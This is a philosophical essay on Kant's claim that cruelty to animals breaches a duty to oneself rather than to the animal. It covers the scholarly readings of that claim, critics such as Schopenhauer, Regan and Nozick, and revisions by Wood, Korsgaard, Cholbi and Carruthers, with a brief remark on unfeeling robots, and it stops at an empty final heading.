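# Direct and indirect duties: from Kant on animals to cruelty toward robots

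## Kant on animals: a duty to oneself

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that people owe animals nothing, but that tormenting one is still wrong. He denied that we have direct duties to animals, which we would owe to the animals themselves, and accepted only indirect duties, which concern animals but which people owe to themselves or to one another. His only published discussion of the matter is very short, taking up §16 and §17 of the *Metaphysik der Sitten* (*Metaphysics of Morals*, 1797). A longer and livelier treatment survives in notes that students took at his lectures on ethics. The book and the notes differ, and those differences are behind much of the disagreement over why he thought cruelty was wrong. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, so 6:443 means page 443 of volume 6.

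### Who can bind whom

The argument originates in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where Kant divides beings into persons and things (4:428). Persons are rational beings who can act on principles and set themselves ends, so nobody may use them merely as a means. Beings without reason, including animals, have only a relative worth, as means to somebody's purpose. Kant did credit animals with sensation and choice (6:442), whereas Descartes had thought them machines. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he remarks that a horse or a dog can awaken love in us, and a volcano fear, but that we feel respect only for persons (5:76).

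That animals are things in this sense does not yet settle whether anyone can have a duty to them. Kant settles it in §16 (6:442) with a claim about what a duty to someone is. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. To have a duty to a being is to stand under a moral constraint that comes from that being's will.
2. Only a person has a will that can constrain others in this way, and it must be a person whom we can meet in experience.
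3. Experience acquaints us with no persons except human beings. Animals feel and choose, but they do not reason.
4. So human beings have duties only to human beings, themselves included.

The requirement of experience excludes God and the angels, who might be persons but whom nobody has observed. Animals fail the requirement of personhood. A creditor can hold a debtor to his debt or release him from it, but a horse cannot do either because it cannot make a demand on anyone or recognise a demand made on it. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, describes this as a condition of mutual moral constraint. He argues that even Christine Korsgaard, who has worked out the fullest Kantian case for duties toward animals, keeps this condition, and that her duties "towards" animals are therefore only duties regarding them.

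Kant held two separate beliefs that together exclude animals from the beings to whom we can owe duties: that only rational nature has unconditional worth, and that every duty must be a duty to some particular person who has that nature. Allen Wood calls the second the personification principle, and Tonetto (2017), in *Kant's Concept of Indirect Duties and Environmental Ethics*, follows him in treating it as the step that shuts animals out. Someone could accept the first belief, reject the second, and argue that respect for reason requires some regard for creatures that share parts of what makes reason possible. Neither belief favours the human species as such. A rational being of another species would count as a person, and Kant thought it inconceivable that anyone could have a duty to a mere body, even a human one.

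Kant thinks that people who keep a dog have a real duty to feed and shelter it, but that they owe this duty to themselves. Most of them would say they owe it to the dog. Kant calls this mistake an "amphiboly", a logician's word for an ambiguity that leads reasoning astray, which he had already used in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for a similar mistake in theoretical thinking. In German, a duty *gegen* someone is a duty to that person, and a duty *in Ansehung* of something is a duty with regard to it. On Kant's view, people mistake a duty *in Ansehung* of the dog for a duty *gegen* the dog. According to Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, the natural lawyers Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Thomasius made this pair of phrases common in the seventeenth century.

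In *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, Timmermann (2005) imagines someone who has promised a parent to look after a child. The carer attends to the child, but the parent holds the carer to the promise. Timmermann grants that the comparison is imperfect, since a child will one day be a full person and the carer volunteered. It still shows that the one being cared for and the one who holds the claim can be different.

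In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Svoboda says that an agent A has an indirect duty regarding a being E₁ if and only if A has a direct duty to some being Eₙ, and that duty requires something pertaining to E₁. The indirect duty binds A only because the direct duty does, and Eₙ can be anyone to whom a duty can be owed, including A. Kant denies that we owe the direct duty to the dog, so he has to say to whom we owe it. It could be other people, whom a man hardened by cruelty might go on to hurt, or the man himself.

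### What §17 forbids and what it allows

Kant begins §17 (6:443) with minerals and plants. He argues that a propensity to destroy beautiful things in inanimate nature for no purpose, which he calls *spiritus destructionis*, goes against a human being's duty to himself because it weakens or uproots a feeling that is not itself moral but prepares the way for morality. This feeling is the disposition to love something, such as crystal formations or the beauty of plants, without intending to use it. He seems to think that a person who can enjoy a crystal without wanting anything from it has had some practice in looking beyond his own advantage, and that smashing the crystal for fun undoes that practice.

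Timmermann points out that Kant's examples of lifeless things all come from nature and never include an artefact, and wonders why. Perhaps Kant thought that breaking an artefact does no psychological harm to the person who breaks it, or perhaps the maker's interests would have complicated the example. Or perhaps natural objects were his favourite examples of beauty.

Cruelty to animals is, in the standard English translation, "far more intimately opposed" to the same duty. Kant argues that violent and cruel treatment dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering, which weakens and gradually roots out a natural predisposition that is very useful to morality in relations with other people. Cruelty to animals is presumably more opposed to the duty than destroying crystals is because sympathy with pain is much more closely connected to treating people well than an appreciation of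 minerals is.

Kant does not think compassion for animals has moral worth on its own, and he says the same of sympathy between human beings. Later in the book he writes that sharing the sufferings of others is not in itself a duty, though taking an active part in their fate is. People therefore have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings as a means to it (6:457). Baranzke relies on this parallel. Compassion for a horse and compassion for a neighbour have the same auxiliary role in Kant's system, but the neighbour also has a claim to respect in his own right.

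In the same paragraph, Kant then considers some common practices. Human beings may kill animals, provided they do it quickly and without pain. They may also put animals to work, provided the work does not strain them beyond their capacities; Kant adds that people have to put up with such work themselves. He abhors agonising experiments on animals for the sake of mere speculation, when the experimenter could achieve the same end without them. This allows for painful experiments that serve a serious purpose and have no substitute. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, compares this position with the modern "3Rs", the rule that researchers should replace animals where they can, use as few as possible and hurt them as little as possible. The two are similar, but many present-day regulations also require that the benefits outweigh the animals' suffering. Kant has no such requirement,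 because he gives the suffering no moral weight of its own.

Finally, Kant says that a person should be grateful for the long service of an old horse or dog, as if it had been a member of the household. In a single sentence that uses both German phrases, he says that this gratitude belongs indirectly to a human duty with regard to (*in Ansehung*) these animals, but that directly it is only ever a duty of the human being to himself (*gegen sich selbst*).

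### The lectures

Kant lectured on ethics for decades from a textbook by Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten, which had headings for duties to beings beneath us and beings above us. This is why the English volume of the lecture notes, Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*, contains a passage on animals and spirits, followed by one on inanimate objects. Kant begins the discussion of animals (27:459–460 in the Academy edition) by denying that we have any direct duties to them. He argues that animals are not self-conscious and exist as a means to an end, which is man. He adds that we can ask why animals exist, but that it makes no sense to ask why man exists.

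Kant then adds an idea that he left out of §17, that animals are "analogues" of humanity. Their behaviour resembles human behaviour and springs from similar principles, so we practise our duties to people when we respond to it as we would to a person's. In his example, a dog has served its master long and faithfully. A person who gave such service would deserve a reward, so by analogy the master should keep the dog until it dies. If he shoots it because it can no longer earn its keep, he does not fail in any duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but the act is inhuman and damages in him the humanity that he has a duty to show toward mankind.

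The rest of Kant's discussion is mostly anecdote. He mentions William Hogarth's four engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which a child torments a dog or a cat, a grown man runs over a child with his cart, and the series ends in murder. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry from a German reference centre for bioethics, adds that the main character is called Tom Nero and that surgeons cut up his corpse after his execution. Kant thought the prints should make an impression on children. He also told his students, without giving a source, that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them. As a contrasting example, he described how Leibniz observed a tiny worm and then put it back on the tree with its leaf so that it would come to no harm. Kant thought vivisectors act cruelly but can justify it, because their aim is praiseworthy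 and animals are man's instruments, whereas nobody can justify the same cruelty for sport.

The idea that links these stories is older than Kant. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explained the Bible's rules against cruelty to animals in much the same way, as a means of keeping people from becoming cruel to one another. Baranzke calls it a traditional argument that Hogarth's prints had made popular. She writes that Kant's remarks helped inspire the first animal protection laws in German states in the nineteenth century, but that lawmakers adopted his warning that cruelty to animals hardens people and left out the duty to oneself.

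Kant never authorised the lecture notes and, Camenzind reports, was sceptical of student notes in general. Camenzind also compared the different sets and found that their passages on animals match closely, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. In *Kant in the Classroom*, a catalogue of the surviving manuscripts, Steve Naragon reports that research in 1926 showed twelve of them to be copies of a single ancestral set, and he adds a thirteenth. Copies of one original will agree even if the original was inaccurate, so for most purposes these thirteen manuscripts count as one source.

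In the notes, Kant says that our duties to animals are indirect duties to humanity. Timmermann suspects that the student who took the notes wrote "to" animals where Kant's terminology requires "regarding". He thinks Kant probably said that all indirect duties regarding animals are direct duties to the self. This is a reasonable conjecture. In any case, "humanity" is ambiguous in Kant, since it can mean all people taken together or the rational nature in each person, including oneself.

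### Two readings

On the causal reading, Kant objects to cruelty to animals because it makes a person more likely to be cruel to human beings. This is now called the brutalization argument. Svoboda calls this reading the orthodox interpretation and cites Skidmore (2001) and Nussbaum (2004) for it. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals* (Sebo 2005) similarly describes Kant as holding that we have indirect duties to animals only "insofar as our treatment of them affects human beings". The best evidence for this reading is in Kant's lectures, where he says that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with men. He concludes there that all duties regarding animals, spirits and lifeless objects aim indirectly at our duties to mankind.

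On the rival reading, Kant means literally what he writes in §17, that cruelty to animals goes against a human being's duty *to himself*. A cruel person therefore breaches that duty even if he never harms another human being. Lara Denis, Timmermann, Svoboda, Baranzke and Camenzind all read the *Metaphysics of Morals* in roughly this way. In *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, Sargentis defends this as Kant's own position and argues that nobody can turn it into an account of direct duties to animals without breaking with Kant's basic principles.

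The published text supports this second group quite strongly. The heading over §§16–18 describes the error as mistaking a human being's duty to himself for a duty to other beings, and does not mention duties to one's neighbours. Baranzke adds an argument from the layout of the book. Kant placed the passage at the end of the part on perfect duties to oneself, but if he had wanted to protect other people, it would have fitted more naturally in the later part on duties to others.

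Kant's two discussions of lifeless nature support the same reading. In the lectures, a man ought not to spoil the beauty of nature because someone else may still have a use for what he does not need. Kant says he need not consider the thing itself, but he should consider his neighbour. §17 does not mention the neighbour and objects only to what destruction does to the destroyer's own capacity for disinterested love. Notes by another student, Vigilantius, fall between the two. There Kant still speaks of the "useable objects of nature", but he also says that our need to love things outside us must not be self-serving (27:709–710). Kant seems to have changed a duty to others into a duty to oneself, for crystals and animals alike.

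Svoboda also argues from Kant's use of the word "duty". Kant describes a benefactor who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, but who helps people because he ought to. This man fulfils his duties to others without sympathy. So a person who blunts his sympathy by being cruel to animals has made those duties harder to fulfil but has not yet violated one, and on the causal reading the ban on cruelty is only good advice. Kant, however, writes that a person "has a duty to refrain" from cruelty. I think this argument succeeds against the causal reading, but it also raises a problem for the opposing reading.

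If a man can do everything morality requires without sympathy, it is unclear why he should have a duty to himself to preserve it. Timmermann accepts the difficulty and concludes that indirect duties are "duties" only in a manner of speaking. If I owe you money and can pay only by cheque, he explains, I have to write the cheque, but doing so is good only as a way of settling the debt. Similarly, looking after one's moral capacities is a real and direct duty to oneself, and decency to animals is a means to it. Kant speaks of indirect duties to promote one's own happiness (4:399) and to acquire wealth (6:388) in the same sense. Timmermann therefore faults Denis for calling duties regarding animals "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties". He also concludes that if cruelty did not harm our moral capacities, there would be no duty to avoid it.

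Svoboda gives the prohibition more force. He bases it on the duty to increase one's own moral perfection, which Kant classes as an imperfect duty. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a general aim, whereas a perfect duty requires or forbids a definite kind of action. Svoboda insists that the aim is just as binding even though it is general. A person who must cultivate virtue may not do what erodes it, and in his view knowingly inflicting any unnecessary harm does so. Harm is unnecessary when its end is trivial, or when some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve the same end.

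Baranzke and Camenzind classify the duty as a perfect one, and Camenzind takes this to put animals under the protection of Kant's highest category of duty. The position of §17 in the book supports them, though not conclusively, because Kant labels the section "episodic", a digression, and a digression at the end of a part need not share every feature of what comes before it. Kant's wording also gives them some support. He writes of weakening and uprooting a predisposition that a person already has, and a rule against destroying something is easier to read as a ban on definite acts than as a call to self-improvement.

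The familiar objection that Kant relies on doubtful psychology applies to his published work as well as his lectures, though Camenzind claims it applies only to the lectures. Kant's stated reason in §17 is that cruelty dulls shared feeling, which is a psychological claim as open to refutation as the one about butchers. In the book, his argument no longer depends on harm to another human, but it still depends on cruelty's effect on the cruel person.

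The old dog is the only example that is hard to explain by dulled sympathy. Kant permits quick and painless killing, and a good shot may cause the dog no pain. If shooting it is still wrong, as he says in the lectures, it must be wrong because it is ungrateful. That is close to the character argument, on which an act is wrong because of the trait it shows. Kant does not develop the point, and in §17 he asks for gratitude without mentioning shooting.

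### A cruel person with no one left to harm

The readings differ over a man who lives alone on an island, knows that no ship will ever come, and tortures the goats there for amusement.

On the causal reading, the man does nothing wrong, because there is nobody for his hardened character to hurt. A defender might answer that the man cannot be sure that no ship will come, but then what he does to the goats is more wrong the likelier his rescue is, which is strange.

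If cruelty breaches a duty to oneself, the castaway still does wrong, even though no one else is on the island. On Timmermann's and Svoboda's readings, the wrong lies in the damage he does to his own moral capacities. But Kant values the predisposition for its service in one's relations with *other people*, and the castaway has no such relations. The best answer to this problem comes from Kant's paragraph on talents (§19, 6:444), which says that a person owes it to himself not to let his natural powers rust, regardless of any advantage they might bring him. If that holds for a gift for mathematics, it should hold for a disposition that supports morality, even where there is little occasion to use it. Baranzke's and Camenzind's readings avoid the problem, because they treat the cruelty itself as a failure of what the man owes to his own dignity as a moral being.

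Wood imagines a harder case, in which some quirk of human psychology makes people who torture animals kinder to one another, perhaps by letting them vent their aggression. The causal reading would then seem to make torturing puppies a duty. Timmermann's version does little better, because a torturer whose moral capacities were unharmed would have no duty to stop. Whether cruelty to animals spreads to people is an empirical question, but both versions need a favourable answer to some question of this kind to show that the torturer acts wrongly.

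On one view, the cruel act itself breaches the duty to oneself. Only this view condemns a person who is cruel to animals whatever the psychological effects of the cruelty, but it has the least support in what Kant published. Baranzke bases it on the place of perfect duties in Kant's system, and on the idea that how a person treats creatures that can suffer decides whether she lives up to her standing as a moral agent. The plainest statement of it, which Svoboda quotes, comes from student notes of Kant's lectures, where he calls any action that torments animals "demeaning to ourselves" and mentions no effect on anyone.

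## Whether Kant gives the right reason against cruelty

Kant thinks torturing a dog is wrong because of what happens to people, whether the torturer himself or those he may later hurt, while most people who object to it think it is wrong because of what happens to the dog. Critics have attacked him for this since 1840, and later philosophers have also questioned his psychological claims and how much a duty can depend on psychology.

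### The dog as victim

Arthur Schopenhauer, who based morality on compassion, quoted §17 in his essay *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) and called Kant's view revolting. He wrote that, on this view, we are to have sympathy for animals only as practice for sympathy with human beings, and the animal is a "pathological phantom" for this practice. "Pathological" in Kant's vocabulary means belonging to feeling. In the section *Confirmations of the Expounded Basis of Morality*, Schopenhauer called the belief that there are no duties toward animals a barbarism of the West, and he counted it in favour of his own theory that compassion protects animals as well as people.

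In his essay *The Case for Animal Rights*, the American philosopher Tom Regan imagines that your neighbour kicks your dog. On what Regan calls an indirect duty view, the neighbour has wronged you. Kant would add that he has also wronged himself. Neither account allows that he has wronged the dog, even though the dog is the one he hurt. In Sebo's harsher example, if animals matter only because people care about them, then decapitating a kitten is no worse than decapitating a teddy bear. Kant's only further reason against decapitating the kitten is the effect on the person who does it.

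This objection is especially awkward for Kant because, as Broadie and Pybus point out in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), he believed that his moral philosophy articulated what ordinary people already think. They argue that ordinary people rightly regard an animal that can suffer as an object of direct moral concern. If so, Kant cannot dismiss that view as confused without giving up some of the support he claims for his theory.

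A Kantian's best reply is to separate a decent person's motive from the philosopher's explanation of why that motive matters. Kant wants people to keep their sympathy alive, and nobody can sympathise with a cat while thinking only about his own character. Müller says that in practice, when a cat hisses, the duty would require us to let ourselves feel for her anxiety and take that feeling as a reason to help. A good Kantian therefore helps the cat because she is frightened. The duty to oneself only explains why it is important to be a person who responds like this. Peter Carruthers later makes a similar reply about motives in defence of contractualism, the theory that moral rules are those rational agents would agree on.

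The reply answers Schopenhauer's charge that Kant's decent person treats the animal as training equipment, but it does not answer Regan's objection, which is about what makes the act wrong rather than what a kind person has in mind. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, argues that disregarding an animal's welfare misuses our moral agency *because* it wrongs the animal, which reverses Kant's explanation. On Kant's account, kicking a dog is wrong in much the same way as getting drunk, which he also treats as a breach of duty to oneself. A Kantian can accept this comparison, but must then say that the person who comforts the cat is mistaken if she believes she owes the cat that comfort.

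The choice of explanation also affects how much protection animals get. Müller points out that a duty to cultivate sympathy and gratitude covers only the animals that awaken these feelings in us. Someone who buys meat from a farm he has never seen may contribute to great suffering without dulling his sympathy. Müller also thinks that such a duty cannot carry much weight. Its purpose is to make us better at fulfilling our duties to people, so it would be perverse to neglect a duty to another person in order to practise. His example is refusing a needy person the use of some land because we want its sublime vegetation for training our aesthetic sense. When the duty conflicts with even a trivial human claim, the animal loses, and Kant can ask for at most some regret.

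### Why cruelty should spread

Robert Nozick raised a different difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If it is all right in itself to do anything to an animal, then a person who understands this and keeps the line between animals and people in mind should be able to kill animals without becoming more dangerous to people. Nozick asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around, and whether enjoying hitting a baseball squarely with a bat makes him more likely to do the same to someone's head. He understands that people are not baseballs, and this seems to be enough to keep him from treating them alike. He grants that whether cruelty spreads from animals to people is an empirical question, but he finds it puzzling that it should.

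*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, a 2004 dissertation, treats the puzzle as an inconsistency in Kant's argument. Kant thinks that people are mistaken when they treat animals as if they were people, yet he relies on animals' resemblance to people to argue for kindness. He would have been more consistent if he had advised us not to make the mistake.

Both versions assume that cruelty spreads through a belief, so a person with the right belief is not at risk. In §17, however, Kant says that cruelty dulls a feeling. Feelings do not always follow beliefs; someone who knows that a spider is harmless may still fear it. Unlike a baseball, a dog whimpers and flinches when it is hit. A man who beats a dog has to ignore signs that would make him stop if they came from a child, and he may learn to ignore those signs whoever they come from. Telling him that dogs have no claims would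 not prevent this, and might even make the signs easier to ignore.

This seems to be a good answer to Nozick, because it explains how cruelty could spread in a clear-headed person. But it does not show that cruelty does spread this way, and ordinary experience suggests that people can suppress a response in one setting and keep it in another. For example, a surgeon who calmly cuts into patients all day may still wince when her son grazes his knee.

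Broadie and Pybus think that the argument proves too much. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. If human beings maltreat animals, they will acquire a tendency to use rational beings merely as means.
2. Animals, for Kant, are things, and things are exactly what we should use as means.
3. So Kant is claiming that using certain things as means leads us to use people as means.
4. The only characteristic that could make a moral difference between animals and other things is rationality, which animals lack.
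5. So the claim must apply to all things, and we have an indirect duty never to use anything as a means.

The conclusion is absurd, since it would forbid using a hammer. Broadie and Pybus add that it contradicts Kant's own imperative of skill, the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means to it. They suspect that Kant called animals "analogues" of humanity because he saw the difficulty. In their view, he excluded animals from morality and then tried to bring them back in covertly.

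Regan answered Broadie and Pybus in a short note in 1976 and again in his book *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that Kant says it is wrong to *maltreat* animals, not that it is wrong to use them as means, for example as beasts of burden. A blind man who uses a guide dog may treat it with love and devotion. When Broadie and Pybus returned to the subject in 1978, they set out Regan's interpretation in full, which is that when we maltreat animals we treat rationality, in ourselves or in others, as a mere means, or at least risk doing so.

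Regan is clearly right about the text, since §17 permits people to work animals within their capacities. The distinction is also familiar from Kant's ethics of human relations. In her lecture *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2005) notes that we use the cab driver who takes us to the airport as a means, which is quite different from treating him as a *mere* means.

Regan's answer does not address the fourth step, however. Broadie and Pybus could still restate their charge in terms of maltreatment and ask why battering a dog should corrupt a person when battering an old car does not, given that both are things. That step fails instead because Kant needs only a difference between dogs and cars that affects the person battering them, and this need not be a difference in moral status, or moral standing, which a being has if it counts morally for its own sake. Kant condemns drunkenness but does not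 object to drinking water, because alcohol clouds a person's reason and water does not, though neither has moral status. Dogs differ from cars in that they suffer and show it in ways that resemble ours. The analogy with humanity is therefore a legitimate part of Kant's psychology, but his argument depends on that psychology being true.

### A cruel man who is kind to people

The third complaint concerns this dependence. Kant derives duties from reason as such, so they ought to hold for every rational being. Broadie and Pybus object that whether cruelty to animals makes someone unsympathetic is a contingent fact about human beings. Kant usually tests a maxim by asking whether a person could will it as a universal law, and they note that he never tries to show that a maxim of maltreating animals would fail this test. They conclude that his "indirect duties" are warnings about habits that tend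 to lead to breaches of duty, rather than duties in his own sense.

This version of the objection is too strong. We need facts to work out what any duty requires in a given case. The duty not to poison people covers peanuts only because some people are allergic to them, yet a cook who knowingly serves peanuts to an allergic guest breaks that duty and does not merely ignore a warning. Kant accepts this in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:217), where he says that a metaphysics of morals must often take as its object the particular nature of human beings, which is known only through experience.

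The causal reading is seriously damaged by cases in which cruelty to animals makes someone kinder to people, as it does for Wood's imaginary torturers. Suppose that a man torments stray cats in the evening and is more patient with his children as a result. On the causal reading, he has no duty to stop. A defender may say that nobody can tell in advance that cruelty will affect him this way, so a general rule is safer. But this is only a reason for caution, and if he had been patient with his children for twenty years, that would be good evidence that the caution was unnecessary in his case.

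If cruelty breaches a duty to oneself, a cruel man's kindness to his children is irrelevant. Broadie and Pybus support this point, although they disagree with Kant's conclusion. They argue that every breach of a duty to others is also a breach of a duty to oneself, because in violating any duty we fail to do justice to our own rational nature. The reverse does not hold, since a man who kills himself may breach a duty to himself without using anyone else merely as a means. Duties to others are therefore a proper subset of duties to oneself. They conclude that if a man has failed in his duty with regard to an animal, it should always be possible to show this by showing that he has failed in a duty to himself, without considering other people.

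We can also infer little about the father's sympathy from his good conduct. He is gentle because he has let off steam, and he may feel much less than he used to when another creature is in pain. If so, he has damaged a capacity he has a duty to himself to preserve, and his children have been treated well only by luck.

The objection about his effect on other people therefore defeats the causal reading but not the argument from a duty to oneself. If his cruelty also left his sympathy intact, it would still be wrong only on the view that the cruel act itself breaches that duty.

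### Kantians who give animals more

None of these defences implies that cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog, so several philosophers who accept much of Kant's ethics have tried to revise what he says about animals. Müller divides the Kantian literature into conservatives, who keep Kant's denial of duties to animals, and progressives, who revise it. Most progressives keep Kant's account of duties to human beings and add a separate class of duties to animals on a different basis. They then have to show that these new duties are owed to animals and are not just more duties *regarding* animals.

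Sebo tries to show that Kantians need such a revision for the sake of human beings. He argues that if only rational nature matters directly, the human body matters only because it supports that nature. We would then have a direct duty not to anaesthetise a patient before surgery, since anaesthesia suspends reason, but only an indirect duty not to cut off someone's limb against his will, since he can still reason without it. A Kantian can reply that respect for a rational being includes respect for his choices as well as his ability to choose, and that the patient consents to the anaesthetic while the victim does not consent to losing his limb. Sebo's argument is stronger when he says that much of what we want others to respect, such as freedom from pain, matters to us because we are animals. Christine Korsgaard builds her theory on a similar thought.

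Allen Wood made an earlier and more modest proposal in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998). He keeps Kant's belief in the worth of reason and drops only the personification principle, so that respect for reason extends to its parts and preconditions wherever they occur. A small child does not yet have a rational will, but it would be strange to claim to honour reason while feeling free to abuse a child who is developing it. Animals have desires, feel pain and act on what they perceive. Cholbi, summarising Wood, calls such capacities part of the "infrastructure" of rational nature.

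It is hard to explain why a part or precondition should share the value of the whole. Sebo's remark about the human body also applies here. He says that valuing our animal nature because it happens to house reason would be like giving a dog moral status because it lives in a building that also houses a human being. A dog has some of the same capacities as a child but, unlike the child, is not on the way to becoming a person, so it is less clear that someone who hurts it shows disrespect for reason.

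Korsgaard begins with what people do when they choose something. Her argument in the book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), as Müller sets it out, has four main steps:

1. When I decide to go out for a cup of coffee, I treat this end as giving me reasons to act. I also treat it as giving other people reasons, for example not to block my way needlessly. In her terms, I take it to be good absolutely.
2. I have no special insight into the value of coffee. I take the end to be good absolutely because it is good for me, and because I take myself to matter.
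3. The self that I take to matter here is not only my rational self. I cannot be respecting my own choice when I first value the coffee, because I have not made the choice yet. I value it simply as a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Other animals are creatures of this kind too. To be consistent, I must treat what is good for them as good absolutely.

In a shorter piece, *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, Korsgaard puts the conclusion in terms of moral standing, which a creature has if our moral decisions should give weight to its good for its own sake. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, she argues that animals should also have legal rights.

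Müller's criticism applies even if these steps are sound. Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which we can owe someone a duty: their authority makes the law for us, or the law's content protects them. We owe duties to human beings in both senses, but to animals only in the second. Müller points out that a duty that protects a being without coming from its authority is what Kant meant by a duty *regarding* that being. The only lawgiver left in Korsgaard's account is the human agent, so her duties "towards" animals look to Müller like Kantian duties to oneself. Korsgaard also says that animals "obligate" us by reminding us of what we share with them. Kant could say nearly the same of the hissing cat, which unwittingly shows us what our duty of sympathy requires.

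Müller also doubts that these duties can be as weighty as duties to people, as Korsgaard wants them to be. We have them because we must be consistent in how we value ourselves, and consistency is often a minor matter. Someone who has planted a vegetable garden may owe it to herself to tend it until the harvest, but helping another person in need comes first.

Müller seems to be right that Korsgaard's duties are not direct in Kant's sense, but he goes too far in calling the difference between her and Kant merely semantic. Kant thinks we should relieve a dog's pain to preserve our own capacity for sympathy, whereas Korsgaard thinks we should relieve it because it is bad for the dog, and what is bad for the dog matters. This answers much of Schopenhauer's complaint, even if the dog still has no authority to demand anything. Müller would prefer to drop the requirement of mutual constraint. He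 notes that Kant derives particular duties from two general ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, and neither obviously requires that the other party be able to bind us in return.

Cholbi revises Kant's theory of value. Kant holds that the good will is good without condition and that everything else is good only when a good will accompanies it. Courage, for instance, is bad in a criminal. Cholbi argues that an animal's welfare fits neither category. It is good for a cheetah to hunt gazelles and defend its territory, and no human being's will, good or bad, affects this. Asking how a cheetah's welfare relates to the good will is, he says, like asking whether Paris is north or south of the Sea of Tranquility on the moon. He concludes that animal welfare is good for its own sake and is therefore an end in itself, although it lacks the dignity of a person.

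On Cholbi's view, the resulting duty is imperfect, so we need not promote animal welfare at every opportunity. Because animals have no dignity, we may also trade the welfare of one against that of others, which we may not do with people. Wardens may, for example, sterilise some animals to keep a population in balance. It is wrong to keep farm animals in miserable conditions, but we need not be vegetarians, and a hiker may shoot a bear to save a child.

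Many Kantians will ask why a good unconnected with our own rational will should bind us. Cholbi admits that his only defense of the duty to promote animal welfare is that moral agents must respond appropriately to what is good. He also concedes that, on his account, animal welfare has value but animals as such do not. Critics may then say that we owe the duty to nobody. He replies that if we neglect it, only the animals could be wronged. This assumes that every breach of duty wrongs someone. But a duty not to let a great painting rot in an attic, if there is one, may be owed to no one, and a duty to promote welfare might be the same.

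Korsgaard's and Cholbi's revisions both require the animal to have a good of its own, so neither would cover a machine that feels nothing. In her book, Korsgaard distinguishes the functional good of an engine, which runs better with oil, from the final good of a creature to whom its own condition matters. Dropping an unfeeling robot may break it, but it would not be bad for the robot in the final sense. The robot would also lack the kind of welfare that Cholbi says we have a duty to promote, which involves the capacity to flourish or suffer that we share with animals.

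It is less clear what Wood's revision implies for robots, because he ties moral concern to the parts and preconditions of reason. Animals have some of these, including feeling, but a machine that planned and corrected its own mistakes might have others without feeling anything. Whether that would be enough depends on which parts count and why, and Wood's case for animals is weak on the same point. A toy that only whimpers when hit has no part of reason, so it would not qualify for moral concern on Wood's view either. Kant's original view is in one way more generous than any of the revisions, since it forbids the wanton destruction of crystals, which have neither reason nor a good of their own.

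## Carruthers: why a contract among rational agents leaves animals out

Peter Carruthers agrees with Kant that people owe nothing to animals, but he does not rely on Kant's claims about the special worth of reason. As a contractualist, he argues that rational agents drawing up rules for their dealings with one another would have no reason to include animals. He made the case in his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), mainly in the chapters *Contractualism and Animals* and *Contractualism and Character*. He revised and shortened it in the essay *Against the Moral Standing of Animals* (2012), which also circulates under the book's title.

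Carruthers thinks it is wrong to set fire to a cat, and he accepts that his theory has to explain why. He follows a method called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust a moral theory and our firmest moral convictions until they fit each other. A theory that allowed people to burn cats would fit those convictions badly, and one that allowed them to kill babies, who are not rational agents either, would fit much worse. Most of his argument addresses these two problems.

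### The terms of the contract

The later essay defines a rational agent as a creature that can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about what a whole community would gain or lose by adopting a given rule. Carruthers thinks no animal meets this demanding definition, though he calls the claim slightly more controversial for chimpanzees and gorillas. Species itself is irrelevant, so rational Martians would have full moral standing, as would any animals that turned out to be rational agents.

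Whether animals have feelings is irrelevant to Carruthers's argument too. In the same essay, he assumes that many animals feel pain and fear, and that their experiences are conscious in much the way ours are. He had earlier defended a theory of consciousness on which most animals, and perhaps all, would probably lack conscious experience. He explains in a note that he can assume otherwise here because it makes no important difference to this debate. That seems right, since his argument excludes animals for not being rational agents, and having conscious feelings would not make them rational agents.

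He runs the argument through two versions of contractualism. The first comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagines people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of psychology and economics, but not their own talents, tastes or place in society. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on behind the veil.
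2. These agents choose out of broad self-interest, wanting things such as happiness, freedom and power. They may not appeal to any moral belief, because the contract has to produce morality and cannot presuppose it.
3. Each of them might turn out to be any rational agent, so each will want rules that protect all rational agents.
4. None of them will turn out to be anything else, so none has a self-interested reason to give basic rights to creatures that are not rational agents.
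5. Animals are not rational agents.
6. So animals have no moral standing.

The second version comes from T. M. Scanlon and has no veil. Real people, knowing who they are, look for rules that nobody who shared the aim of unforced agreement could reasonably reject. Many real people love animals, so it seems they could reject any rule that ignored animals. Carruthers replies that if strong feeling were enough for a veto, hardly any rule would survive, because other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love and worship. People can, however, reasonably reject a rule that lets others interfere in their lives at whim. Everyone has the same reason to reject such a rule, and everyone gains by giving up the power to interfere.

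This does not fit easily with a remark in the later essay that some people would veto any rule giving animals standing, because they would lose by it. If love of animals is too partial a reason for a veto, a farmer's profits seem too partial as well. Carruthers could answer that a person who gives up the freedom to rob others is protected from robbery in return, whereas a farmer who gives up the freedom to cage hens gets nothing back from the hens. That answer is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it shows how much the theory depends on exchange between parties who can harm and protect each other.

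### No trustees, and no ignorance of species

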